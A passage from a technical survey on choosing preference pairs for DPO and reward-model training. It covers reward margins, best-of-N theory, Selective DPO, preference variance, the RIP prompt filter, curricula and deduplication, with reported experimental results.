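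On UltraFeedback prompts, when the rejected response was always the worst one, changing the chosen response from second-worst to best raised the length-controlled win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When the chosen response was always the best one, changing the rejected response from second-best to worst raised the win rate only from 33.6% to 36.5%.

A stricter test varied one factor at a time. Improving the chosen responses while keeping the margins about the same size added 7.1 to 8.7 points. Widening the margins while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 0.8 to 1.4 points, even though the average margin more than tripled in one of the two comparisons.

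Pairing the best response with the worst still gave the highest win rate. This doesn't necessarily contradict Xiao and colleagues, because the worst of five responses is rarely an extreme outlier, and their Llama model also did well with the highest- and lowest-scoring responses out of five.

Ranking by margin alone treats a pair scored 13 and 6 the same as a pair scored 8 and 1. For DPO, the first pair is probably more valuable, so a team could set a minimum score for the chosen response before ranking by margin. Large margins may even work well in DPO partly because they tend to come with good chosen responses.

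This finding may not apply to reward models, because they have to rank poor responses as well as good ones, while DPO works partly by imitating the chosen responses. When Pan and colleagues sampled the rejected responses from the model as it trained, DPO reached 37.6%, and plain supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses reached 35.8%.

### Requiring a minimum margin

Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) is a form of iterative DPO that only uses pairs above a minimum margin. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) tested how much this minimum matters. In each of three rounds, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters generated responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o rated those responses and one of its own from 0 to 6. The chosen response in a pair needed a rating of at least 5, and the rejected one had to score lower than the chosen one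 by the required margin.

| Required margin | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6 |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1 |

The win rate barely changed while the number of pairs fell by 99%. Every setting beat the original model, which scored 31.7%. (GPT-4o was both the judge and the opponent, so these figures are not comparable with other AlpacaEval results.)

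The experiment confounds the margin with the amount of training, so it doesn't show that the margin is unimportant. The 1,815 pairs fill only about 57 batches, compared with about 4,600 for the largest set. If wider margins made each pair more useful, the loss of data could have hidden the benefit. The mix of pairs also changed, with GPT-4o's own response chosen in about 30% of pairs at the two lowest settings and in 35% to 38% at the others.

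Tsai and colleagues also ran each setting only once. The sampling error of a raw win rate was up to 1.9 points, so a spread of 2.4 points could easily be due to chance.

A random control would have separated the effect of margin from the effect of quantity. If 1,815 random pairs from the largest set had also given about 38%, most of that set would be redundant. If they had done much worse, that would show that the wide margins made up for the missing data.

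The small effect is still consistent with Pan and colleagues' results. The average rating of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so almost all the extra margin came from worse rejected responses.

### What a reward model learns from the best of N

The experiments so far used DPO or its variants. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) instead analyzes how the number of candidates per prompt, N, affects what a reward model learns. The best of the N candidates becomes the chosen response. In the simplest version, the rejected response is a separate random sample.

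Let q be the share of possible responses that are worse than a given response. That response is the best of N only if the other N − 1 candidates are all worse, which has probability q^(N−1). It therefore appears among the chosen responses about N × q^(N−1) times as often as among the rejected ones. Training on the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the logarithm of this ratio. If there are many possible responses and none is common, this gives

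learned reward = (N − 1) log q + constant

The reward rises with q, so the model ranks responses correctly at any N. But the size of a margin depends heavily on N. The margin between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is (N − 1) × log(0.9 / 0.5). For the same two responses, that is 0.59 when N = 2, 4.1 when N = 8 and 8.8 when N = 16.

In practice, the rejected response is usually either a random one of the same N candidates or the worst of them. If the judge makes no mistakes, the better response then always wins, so larger margins keep lowering the loss and there is no exact formula. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, when the rewards have a fixed bound, the margins approach those of the simpler versions as N grows.

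Earlier work showed that rewards with larger margins are easier to learn. But when every training pair consists of the best and worst of N candidates, a large N narrows the range of comparisons, and the reward model is trained on hardly any pairs of middling responses. Margins grow in proportion to N, while connectivity, or how well the training pairs cover the comparisons in the test, can shrink exponentially.

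The best N therefore depends on how many labelled pairs a team can collect. In a simulation, a large N was better with few pairs. With 131,072 pairs, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points.

With real responses to UltraFeedback prompts, a large N also helped when pairs were scarce, but it never became harmful. Reward models reached the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs at N = 16 as with 8,192 pairs at N = 2. The 8,192 pairs required half as many generated responses, so they are the cheaper option if labelling costs little. Only simulated data therefore support the predicted harm from a large N. However, these reward models were just a final layer trained on top of a fixed language model, so full training might give a different result.

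Under the formula, the margin between two responses also grows with the share of possible responses that fall between them, so a team can widen the margins it cares about by choosing which candidates to add. For safety, the important margin is between harmful and acceptable responses, so mediocre responses, which fall between the two, are useful candidates. When Pukdee and colleagues added more low-scoring candidates to a safety dataset, the reward model became more accurate, while adding high-scoring ones made it much worse.

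### Margins that ignore the prompt

A reward model can learn to prefer one response to another regardless of the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested a published reward model on pairs from its own training data, but replaced the prompts with unrelated ones. The margins stayed centered on their original values.

Their method splits each margin into a prompt-free part, which depends only on the two responses, and a prompt-related part. Let m(x) be the margin between the two responses when the reward model sees them with prompt x. The prompt-free margin f is the number for which

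average over prompts of σ(m(x) − f) = 1/2

Once f is subtracted, the model favors neither response on average across prompts. The average gives more weight to prompts that are more likely to have produced the two responses. It falls steadily as f rises, so a binary search can find f without training another model.

Suppose the margin is 5 with the original prompt, and 3 and 1 with two other equally likely prompts. Then f is 3, because σ(2), σ(0) and σ(−2) average one half. Only 2 of the 5 points in the original margin depend on the prompt.

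During training, Mao and colleagues use the current reward model to calculate f for every pair in a batch. They update the model on the pairs with small prompt-free margins and return the others to the pool, where they may be drawn again.

One test of the method used a dataset built from SHP in which the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs. Ordinary training gave a RewardBench score of 50.6%, and the method gave 55.8%. With 300,000 pairs from the RLHFlow mixture and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score rose from 72% to 82%.

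These results support changing which pairs a model trains on first, but they don't show that a team can delete the rest. The method also ranks f by its signed value, so strongly negative values count as small. A mislabelled pair is likely to have a negative f because its chosen response is worse regardless of the prompt. The method would then prioritise that pair, so a team should remove probable labelling errors before ranking the pairs.

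A large prompt-free margin isn't always a sign of bias. An unfinished sentence is a bad answer to almost any prompt, so a reward model should score it low, but the model doesn't need thousands of examples to learn this.

### Making rejected responses harder

A team can create subtle comparisons instead of searching for them. For the Nemotron-Cascade reward model, Wang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt to be slightly off-topic. The stronger DeepSeek-V3-0324 answered the rewritten prompt, and the weaker original DeepSeek-V3 answered the real one. The stronger model's answer became the rejected response.

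The rejected response is therefore likely to be at least as well written as the chosen one, and its main fault is that it answers a different question. In Mao and colleagues' terms, the prompt-free margin should be close to zero or negative, so the reward model has to use the prompt to rank the pair correctly.

The developers considered this step crucial because the pairs would otherwise be too easy for the reward model. They also tried asking strong models for answers with subtle errors, but this didn't work. About 46,000 of the 82,000 pairs in the final training set came from the two HelpSteer collections. The developers did not report results with and without the constructed pairs, so how much those pairs contributed to the final model is unknown.

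Rejected responses can be too hard for DPO. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on coding and mathematics. The chosen responses were correct answers from a stronger model, and the rejected ones were answers that failed an automatic check. At every model size, wrong answers from smaller models gave better results than the model's own wrong answers. For the 14-billion-parameter model, switching to wrong answers from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model raised accuracy on coding problems from 59.7% to 63.3%.

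Cai and colleagues argue that a model's own mistakes are often too similar to the correct answer to provide much contrast. Meaningless text of the same length, at the opposite extreme, was no better. In the coding experiments, it added little to simply fine-tuning on the correct answers. Wrong answers to other prompts did better than meaningless text, so rejected responses seem to need at least some resemblance to real attempts at the task.

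Accuracy also depended on how probable the wrong answers were under the reference model. In one comparison of wrong answers from the same source, choosing less probable ones gave 63.1% accuracy, compared with 61.9% for more probable ones. Generating wrong answers with a smaller model took between 1% and 50% of the compute needed to generate them with the larger model.

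## Matching difficulty to the model

A pair that is too hard for one model can be useful to another, so selection by difficulty starts with the model about to be trained. It also has to distinguish pair difficulty from prompt difficulty. Pair difficulty is how hard it is for the model to learn to rank a pair as labelled. Prompt difficulty is how poorly the model tends to answer a prompt, regardless of the pair built on it.

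| Prompt | An easy pair | A hard pair |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: name the capital of France | "Paris" against "Lyon" | Two correct answers, one slightly friendlier |
| Hard: prove a difficult theorem | A serious attempt against an empty response | Two flawed proofs, one with a smaller gap |

A margin measures only the difference in reward between the two responses in a pair, so it can be the same for a prompt the model answers well and one it answers badly.

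### Learned step and validation loss

Gao and colleagues measure pair difficulty by how long a model takes to learn a pair during DPO:

learned step = the smallest t₀ for which the implicit margin stays above δ at every step t > t₀

They set δ to 0.4 and measured the learned step only on held-out pairs, so the order of the training data couldn't affect it directly. To test whether difficulty is a stable property, they tracked 300 UltraFeedback pairs through 40 training runs, using four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten random training subsets for each. The models learned the pairs in much the same order in every run.

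Computing the learned step requires testing the model after every update, which is too expensive for a whole collection. Gao and colleagues therefore use the DPO loss on pairs that the model has not seen:

validation loss = −log σ(implicit margin under a model trained on other pairs)

For each of the four models, the rank correlation between the average learned step and the average validation loss was between 0.92 and 0.93. Their selection method, Selective DPO, has four steps:

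1. Split the collection in half at random and train a copy of the model with DPO on each half.
2. Compute the validation loss of every pair with the copy that did not train on it.
3. Repeat with two more random splits, which makes six trained copies, and average the three losses for each pair.
4. Keep the pairs with the lowest average loss (50% of them for UltraFeedback) and train the original model on them with DPO, from easiest to hardest.

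The loss falls as the margin rises, so this method is almost the same as keeping the pairs with the largest signed implicit margins. The first pairs it discards are the ones Qi and colleagues would keep. It also avoids two weaknesses of other implicit margins, because the scorer is a copy of the model to be trained and never scores pairs it was trained on.

Explicit margins are a poor substitute for validation loss as a measure of difficulty. When Gao and colleagues divided pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups by validation loss, the groups overlapped heavily in response length, reward-model margin and the difference between GPT-4's ratings.

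The reason to use Selective DPO is to get a better model. It doesn't save compute on a single run, because training six copies, each on half the pairs, takes as much compute as three full runs, and the final run on half the pairs brings the total to 3.5 before any scoring.

### Results of Selective DPO

In their first experiments, Gao and colleagues trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on two collections of preference pairs, UltraFeedback and a cleaner set of about 7,000 pairs from the data company Argilla. They compared training on all the pairs in random order, all the pairs from easy to hard, and only the easiest 50% or 60% in random order. With a reward model as the judge, models trained on the easier pairs did better in every case. In the easy-to-hard runs, performance dropped once training reached the difficult pairs. The order of the easy pairs made little difference,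 so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult ones.

The main comparison used UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates in percent, with length-controlled (LC) and raw figures for AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | Mistral 7B, LC | Mistral 7B, raw | Mistral 7B, Arena-Hard | Llama 3 8B, LC | Llama 3 8B, raw | Llama 3 8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.4 | 6.2 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
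| DPO, all pairs | 15.1 | 12.5 | 10.4 | 18.2 | 15.5 | 15.9 |
| DPO, suspect labels flipped | 15.4 | 13.1 | 10.9 | 19.1 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| SimPO, all pairs | 21.5 | 20.8 | 16.6 | 22.0 | 20.3 | 23.4 |
| Selective DPO | 27.1 | 28.9 | 17.0 | 24.9 | 25.3 | 24.1 |

Selective DPO raised the raw win rate over plain DPO by 16.4 points for Mistral and 9.8 for Llama. The length-controlled gains were smaller, at 12.0 and 6.7 points. The plain DPO figures come from an earlier paper, so differences in training settings may account for part of these large gains. The table also has no control trained on randomly chosen pairs. The first experiments come closer to having one, because a model halfway through a single pass in random order has seen a random half of the pairs.

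The raw win rates also show a bias towards longer answers. Selective DPO's raw win rate is higher than its length-controlled one, whereas plain DPO's is lower. On Gemma and Qwen models, Selective DPO beat SimPO on raw win rate but merely matched it when length was controlled. Gao and colleagues suspect a bias in the data. Selection could amplify it, because a scorer that has learned to favor long responses gives its lowest losses to pairs in which the chosen response is longer.

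Dropping difficult pairs also removed useful skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Mistral model scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after plain DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the many mathematics problems among the difficult pairs and to the model often giving the right answer in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models lost much less.

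### Whether difficult pairs are mislabelled

Gao and colleagues argue that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. They tested three other explanations by training the Mistral model on the Argilla pairs, sorted from easy to hard:

- **Wrong labels.** They flipped the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs. Performance still dropped when training reached them.
- **Distribution shift.** The difficult pairs might differ so much from the easy ones that the model forgets what it has learned. Mixing randomly chosen pairs into every batch did not help.
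- **A poor learning rate.** Raising or lowering it neither removed the drop nor delayed it.

The first test doesn't rule out label noise, because flipping helps only if more than half of the flipped labels were wrong. Suppose 10% of a collection is mislabelled and all the errors are among the hardest 40%, so that a quarter of the labels in that 40% are wrong. Flipping all the labels in that 40% corrects the wrong quarter but spoils the other three quarters, which raises the share of wrong labels in the collection from 10% to 30%. One would therefore expect performance to drop.

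The examples in the paper suggest a mixture of causes. Around the 60% mark, where performance starts to decline, the labels are correct but the tasks require skills such as long addition or translation from Japanese into Filipino. At the very end, Gao and colleagues describe the pairs as likely mislabelled. In one of these pairs, the task is only to punctuate a phrase about a ferry trip. The chosen response also adds an unrequested paragraph about the route, while the rejected response adds only the punctuation.

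The easiest pairs help explain why the hardest ones have such high losses. In the easiest examples, the rejected response sounds like an excited child, full of giggling and bouncing. One of the hardest examples has a chosen response in much the same style. A model that has learned from most of the collection to avoid this style will rank the rejected response higher in that pair, and training on the pair teaches it to prefer the style.

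The "suspect labels flipped" row in the results table is a better test of label noise, because that run flipped only the labels that a separate reward model, ArmoRM, contradicted. Flipping them raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point on either model. If ArmoRM found most of the errors, label noise explains little of the harm, but nobody measured how many it found. A more decisive experiment would use a strong judge to check the hardest pairs, then remove only the mislabelled ones. If training on the remaining hard pairs still made the model worse, capacity would be the better explanation.

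### Larger models can use harder pairs

The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Gao and colleagues, who trained Qwen 2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs ten times each. They fitted a parabola to the win rates at different retention ratios and took the ratio at its peak as the best.

| Model size | Best retention ratio |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion parameters | 71% |
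| 14 billion parameters | 81% |

The larger models benefited from pairs that harmed the smaller ones. They may be able to learn subtler distinctions, or they may be better at scoring the pairs. If a 14-billion-parameter model ranks only the mislabelled pairs last, while a 3-billion-parameter model mixes them with correct but difficult ones, the larger model can keep more pairs before it reaches the errors. Training the small model on the large model's ranking would help separate the two explanations.

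Gao and colleagues tried the reverse, using a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one. This helped, but slightly less than using the larger model's own ranking. Mostly the same pairs are easy for models of different sizes, so scoring pairs with a small model is a reasonable way to save compute.

All of these results concern DPO, and Gao and colleagues say that their principle may not apply directly to RLHF. The procedure carries over easily to reward models. A team can train reward models on random halves of the data and compute −log σ(m) for the held-out pairs, where m is now the explicit reward margin, but a cut-off tuned for DPO may not suit reward models.

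### Ranking prompts by mean reward

*On the Role of Difficult Prompts in Self-Play Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) selects data by prompt. In the form of self-play it studies, a model trains with DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its own responses to each prompt. The paper measures a prompt's difficulty by the mean score of ten responses, with a low mean indicating a hard prompt.

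The difficulty ranking is fairly consistent across models. Rankings of about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts from two language models had a correlation of 0.68. The hardest quarters of the two rankings shared more than 9,000 prompts, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance. Rankings from two reward models had a similar correlation of 0.72.

Xiao, Kim and colleagues trained models on the hardest quarter of prompts and on three random samples of the same size from the remaining prompts. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent.

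| Model | Before DPO | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1 | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 17.6 | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8 | 34.3 | 34.8 |

Hard prompts improved every model, but they helped Tulu and Mistral less than easier prompts did. Training these two models without the hardest quarter of prompts gave slightly better results than training them on the full set. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, hard and easier prompts helped almost equally. This model has the same base model and number of parameters as the Tulu model, so "capacity" here must mean how well earlier training prepared the model, not its size.

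Stricter pruning produced a clearer benefit:

| Training prompts | Tulu, AlpacaEval 2 | Tulu, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval 2 | Mistral, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 34.4 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 21.2 |
| Random 30% | 33.5 | 34.1 | 27.9 | 20.2 |
| Easiest 30% | 38.9 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 23.1 |

Training on the easiest 30% of prompts beat the random control by 2.9 to 6.0 points. Two other reward models gave similar results for Tulu. The researchers chose 30% because it gave the best results on AlpacaEval 2, and this choice exaggerates the gains on that test. The lead over the full set on Arena-Hard is smaller, at 1.3 and 1.9 points, and is probably a fairer estimate.

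One weakness of mean reward as a measure of difficulty is that the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't make scores comparable across prompts. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A prompt that calls for a one-word answer might therefore get low scores even if the model always answers it correctly. Two reward models with different training methods agree on the ranking, which suggests that it isn't arbitrary, but they could share such a bias.

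### Preference variance

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, avoid this problem by using only differences between responses to the same prompt. They sample several responses, use a reward model to estimate the probability of preferring each one to each of the others, and calculate the variance of those probabilities. Because every pair counts in both directions, the mean is always one half, and so

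PVar = average over pairs of (σ(rᵢ − rⱼ) − ½)²

Preference variance (PVar) is zero if all responses score the same, and it can't exceed 0.25. It differs from the gap between the best and worst scores because it takes all the responses into account. The following three sets of scores are invented and have the same gap of 6:

| Scores of five responses | Gap | PVar |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12, 6 | 6 | 0.10 |
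| 12, 12, 12, 6, 6 | 6 | 0.15 |
| 12, 10.5, 9, 7.5, 6 | 6 | 0.17 |

A single bad response creates a large gap but only a modest PVar, so PVar is less sensitive than the gap to the defective responses at the bottom of a large sample.

Guo and colleagues justify PVar with an upper bound on the size of the DPO gradient for a prompt:

size of the gradient ≤ C × PVar^(1/3)

Here C depends on the length of the responses, β and how strongly the model's outputs change with its parameters. The proof divides pairs by how far their preference probability is from one half. Pairs within a distance c contribute at most a multiple of c. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others make up at most PVar/c² of all pairs. The sum of the two contributions is smallest when c is proportional to the cube root of PVar, which gives the exponent. A thousandfold reduction in PVar therefore lowers the bound only tenfold. The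 bound also does not rule out small gradients for prompts with a high PVar.

This theorem has a more serious problem at the start of training. Its PVar comes from the language model's own implicit rewards, which are all zero at the first step of DPO. The bound therefore implies that every prompt has zero gradient at that step, but the step does change the model. A second theorem uses PVar from an external reward model and adds an error term for the disagreement between the two kinds of reward. Since PVar is at most 0.25, even a small disagreement outweighs it.

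The intuition holds when it is applied to the labels. Let p be the probability that the label favors the first of two responses. If p is close to one half for every pair of responses to a prompt, the training updates from opposite labels nearly cancel, as they do for near ties. The average of (p − ½)² is the PVar that an accurate external reward model would measure, so a model does learn little from a prompt when this PVar is low.

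Guo and colleagues trained models with DPO on the half of the prompts with the highest PVar, the half with the lowest, and a random half. Across two models and two collections, the high-PVar half beat the random half by 0.2 to 3.4 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and by 1.2 to 2.4 points on Arena-Hard. Most of these eight differences are within sampling error, but all are positive.

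They also compared PVar with selecting the prompts with the largest gaps, using reward models of three sizes on HH-RLHF and on WebGPT, a collection of answers to factual questions. PVar was better in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.1 points. Its advantage was largest with the medium-sized reward model on both collections, although they state that it grows when the reward model is weak.

Guo and colleagues got their most striking result by training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest PVar. The length-controlled win rate was 34.3%, against 32.5% for the full set, and the result on Arena-Hard was 30.3%, against 28.8%. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback, but Guo and colleagues describe the labels as human annotations and conclude that PVar can reduce the cost of human labelling, which the experiment did not test. They also did not compare their subset with a random 10%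 of the prompts. Other DPO experiments have found that small random subsets can match or beat a full set, so the 1.8-point gain in win rate may have little to do with PVar.

### Rejecting Instruction Preferences

A varied set of responses can also be a sign of a bad prompt. Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *R.I.P*, argue that unclear or contradictory prompts lead to poor responses and to widely differing ones, as the model has to guess what the user wants. Their filter, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), keeps a prompt only if its preference pair passes three tests:

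- The rejected response has a high enough reward.
- The rejected response is long enough.
- The reward margin between the chosen and rejected responses is small enough.

One experiment applied RIP to 20,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model generated 64 responses to each prompt, and the responses with the highest and lowest rewards formed the pair. The best cut-off for each test was the median. If the three tests had been unrelated, about 2,500 prompts would have passed all of them, but 4,538 did, because the same prompts tend to fail several tests.

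| Prompts and model | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2, all | AlpacaEval 2, RIP | Arena-Hard, all | Arena-Hard, RIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,538 of 20,000 | 48.4 | 57.8 | 37.9 | 43.1 |
| WildChat, Llama 3.3 70B | 17,725 of 40,000 | 54.3 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 82.9 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama 3.1 8B | 5,081 of 10,161 | 25.2 | 34.6 | 26.8 | 35.0 |

These DPO gains are among the largest in the selection literature. Using fewer prompts does not explain them, because unfiltered WildChat sets did worse at every size Yu and colleagues tried.

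Most of the gain came from the tests on the rejected response. With the 8-billion-parameter model, these tests alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 48.4% to 57.1%, and the test on the margin added only 0.7 points. For HelpSteer2, where people rated the responses, the final filter kept pairs based only on whether the rejected response exceeded a minimum length. Surprisingly, this crude rule added 9 points even with length controlled. Long rejected responses may indicate demanding, well-specified prompts, but selecting for them also gives the model fewer examples in which a short answer loses.

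An experiment by Yu and colleagues supports the idea that a poor rejected response reveals a bad prompt rather than a badly chosen pair. They kept all the prompts but replaced each rejected response with a less extreme one, a quarter of the way up the ranking, and the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 stayed at about 48%. Asking a much larger model to rate the prompts directly did not raise the win rate either, which suggests that the responses contain information that is hard to see in the prompt.

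GPT-4 rated about 32% of the original WildChat prompts as low quality and refused to answer about 12% on safety grounds. Both figures fell to zero after RIP filtering. Yu and colleagues present the removal of the refused prompts as a benefit, but it could harm a team that needs safety data. Refusals tend to be short and get low rewards, so the filter removes prompts that could teach a model when to refuse. A reward model trained on the remaining pairs would have few refusals to compare. Filtering safety prompts separately would avoid this.

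RIP selects prompts with small reward gaps, while PVar selects prompts with varied responses, so each can discard prompts the other would keep. Both may have worked because their prompts differed in quality. In raw chat logs, a wide range of responses often means that the prompt is unclear. In a curated collection such as UltraFeedback, it more likely means that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. A team could first require a minimum reward for the rejected response and then rank the remaining prompts by PVar, but neither paper tests this.

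Later work has reused parts of RIP. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) scores each machine-written prompt by the lowest reward among several responses to it. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) describes a filter with all three tests, including the minimum length of 1,878 that Yu and colleagues used for WildChat. That number was the median length of one model's lowest-scoring responses, so a team using a different model or sampling method should calculate its own.

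### Hard prompts and bad prompts

A low reward can mean that a prompt is too hard for the model or badly written. Xiao, Kim and colleagues favor the first explanation because improving the chosen responses did not make hard prompts more useful. They tried taking the best of 20 responses instead of five, and using responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but neither beat the ordinary full set. This is surprising, given how much the quality of the chosen response mattered in the experiments of Pan and colleagues. But the result also fits the second explanation, because a model can learn little from any response to an unclear prompt.

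Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) provide evidence in *Instruction Quality Matters* that many low-scoring prompts are badly written. They had GPT-4o rewrite UltraFeedback prompts when either of two responses scored below a threshold, using criteria such as clarity, completeness and answerability. The model then generated new responses to the rewritten prompts. With DPO on a Llama 3 model, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 11.9% with the original prompts to 18.8% with the rewritten ones. Human reviewers found that 88% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task, and a separate measure of difficulty barely changed.

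Filtering the same data with RIP lowered the win rate to 8.6%. Lee and colleagues started with a weaker model and cleaner prompts than Yu and colleagues did, so a filter designed for chat logs may have removed useful prompts along with the few bad ones. This result is a reason to test RIP before using it on a curated collection.

Rewriting a prompt costs about $0.0026 each time, plus the cost of generating and labeling new responses, so it is practical when a reward model supplies the labels. It is not practical for a fixed set of human preferences, because rewriting a prompt invalidates its existing labels.

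### Ordering pairs instead of dropping them

A curriculum keeps the difficult pairs but trains on them last, in the hope that the model can learn from them once it has mastered the easy ones. For DPO, the evidence is discouraging. Gao and colleagues saw performance fall when training reached the difficult pairs, and Xiao, Kim and colleagues found that training from easy to hard prompts did no better than random order.

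A curriculum can also act as mild pruning. Most training runs lower the learning rate over time. If it falls linearly to zero, the second half of the pairs gets only a quarter of the total learning rate, so putting the hardest pairs there reduces their influence. A fair test of ordering would therefore include a run in random order that gives the hard pairs the same reduced weight.

Curricula may suit reward models better. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (2026) trains reward models on labels from an AI judge, starting with easy pairs and adding harder ones in stages. An AI judge makes most of its mistakes on responses of similar quality, so the hard pairs tend to have the noisiest labels. The reward model therefore learns from the most reliable labels first, but it can still learn the judge's errors from the later pairs. A team can check for this by measuring held-out accuracy after each stage, and can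 stop training when it falls.

### Boundary pairs for generative reward models

A generative reward model is a language model that writes out a comparison of two responses and then gives a verdict. Its verdict can change from one attempt to the next, so how often it is right directly measures a pair's difficulty. In a practice called RightDiff (2026), the model judges each pair eight times, and training uses only the pairs it gets right two to six times.

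The rule makes sense for reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which compare each attempt with the average of its group. If all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong, every attempt equals the average and the pair provides no training signal. The signal is strongest when half of the attempts succeed. Pairs with one or seven correct verdicts still provide some signal, so the rule is stricter than these methods require.

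Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the judge's accuracy on a pair. The chance of keeping a pair follows from the binomial distribution:

| Judge's true accuracy on the pair | Chance of 2 to 6 correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| 50% | 93% |
| 25% or 75% | 63% |
| 10% or 90% | 19% |
| 1% or 99% | 0.3% |

The rule removes trivial pairs and also many mislabelled ones, since a good judge rarely agrees with a clearly wrong label. It does not remove true ties. If two responses are equally good, the judge can only guess, and the pair has a 93% chance of being kept even though its label is arbitrary. A pair is also kept if the judge always prefers whichever response comes first and sees each order four times. Filtering out pairs with weak human preferences or small explicit margins beforehand would remove many of the ties.

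An ordinary reward model gives the same score every time, so repeated attempts don't help measure a pair's difficulty. The equivalent rule is to keep pairs where the model's predicted probability of the labelled preference is between 0.25 and 0.75, or a margin between about −1.1 and 1.1. Selective DPO would keep the easiest pairs, which this rule drops, but both rules discard the pairs that the model ranks most confidently against their labels. Pairs leave the range as the model improves, so a team needs to measure difficulty again during a long training run.

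## Removing duplicates and keeping the subset varied

Margins and difficulty scores rate each pair separately, so a ranking tends to keep all copies of a pair or none, and the highest-scoring tenth of a collection may cover only a few topics. A team can remove copies before selection and select for variety to broaden coverage. Direct evidence that variety helps is more limited for preference pairs than for instruction tuning, where a model learns from single example answers instead of comparisons.

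### Three kinds of duplicates

| What repeats | Example | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Two pairs about descaling a kettle, with four different responses | Keep several, up to a limit |
| A response | One stock refusal is the rejected response in 500 pairs | Limit the number of pairs that contain it |
| The whole pair | The same prompt and the same two responses, in either order | Compare the labels, then keep one |

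Repeated responses are a particular risk for reward models, which can learn to give a text a low score whatever the prompt. Repeated pairs need their labels checked before they are deleted. If three people judged the same pair independently and split two to one, the majority label is better to keep, and the split suggests that the two responses are close in quality. If one collection copied the pair from another, the extra labels add no information.

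Exact copies are easy to find with a hash function, which turns a text into a short code. Identical texts get identical codes, but a single extra space changes the code, so the text needs cleaning first. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, merge different encodings of the same character, convert the prompt to lower case, collapse repeated spaces and trim the ends. To match whole pairs, a team can put the two responses in alphabetical order before hashing, so that copies of a pair get the same code even if their responses are swapped.

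MinHash finds near copies. It splits each text into overlapping sequences of, for example, three words. The similarity J of two texts is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in the two texts combined. Comparing every text with every other would take too long, so MinHash applies a hash function to all the sequences in a text and keeps only the smallest value. The probability that two texts have the same smallest value is J.

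With 128 hash functions, each text gets 128 values, which a team can split into 16 groups of eight. It then compares only texts that match on all eight values in at least one group:

probability of a comparison = 1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁶

This is over 99% at J = 0.9, 95% at J = 0.8 and 6% at J = 0.5.

One similarity threshold does not suit texts of every length. "How do I remove limescale from a kettle?" and the same question with "my kettle" share four of their eight distinct three-word sequences, so their Jaccard similarity J is only 0.5. Changing one word in the middle of a 200-word prompt leaves J at about 0.97.

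Comparing embeddings can reveal paraphrases that share few words. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two embeddings and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. But two arithmetic problems with different numbers can have almost the same embedding but different answers, so a person should read some of the matches near the similarity threshold before deleting anything.

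### Why duplicates come first

Removing duplicates before scoring saves the forward passes needed to score them. It also prevents leakage into held-out scores. Selective DPO scores each pair with models trained on other pairs, but if a copy of the pair is in the other half of the data, the model was trained on that pair too.

The random control subset should also come from the deduplicated collection. Otherwise duplicates take up some of its places, and the selection rule compared with it looks better than it is.

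Several pairs on one prompt can be worth keeping, because the responses in one pair may differ in accuracy and those in another in tone. How much the extra pairs add depends on how they were labelled. In UltraFeedback, four responses form six pairs, but all six labels come from four GPT-4 scores. If A scores above B and B above C, the label for A and C is already known. When people label each pair, each label is a separate judgement and can correct an error in another.

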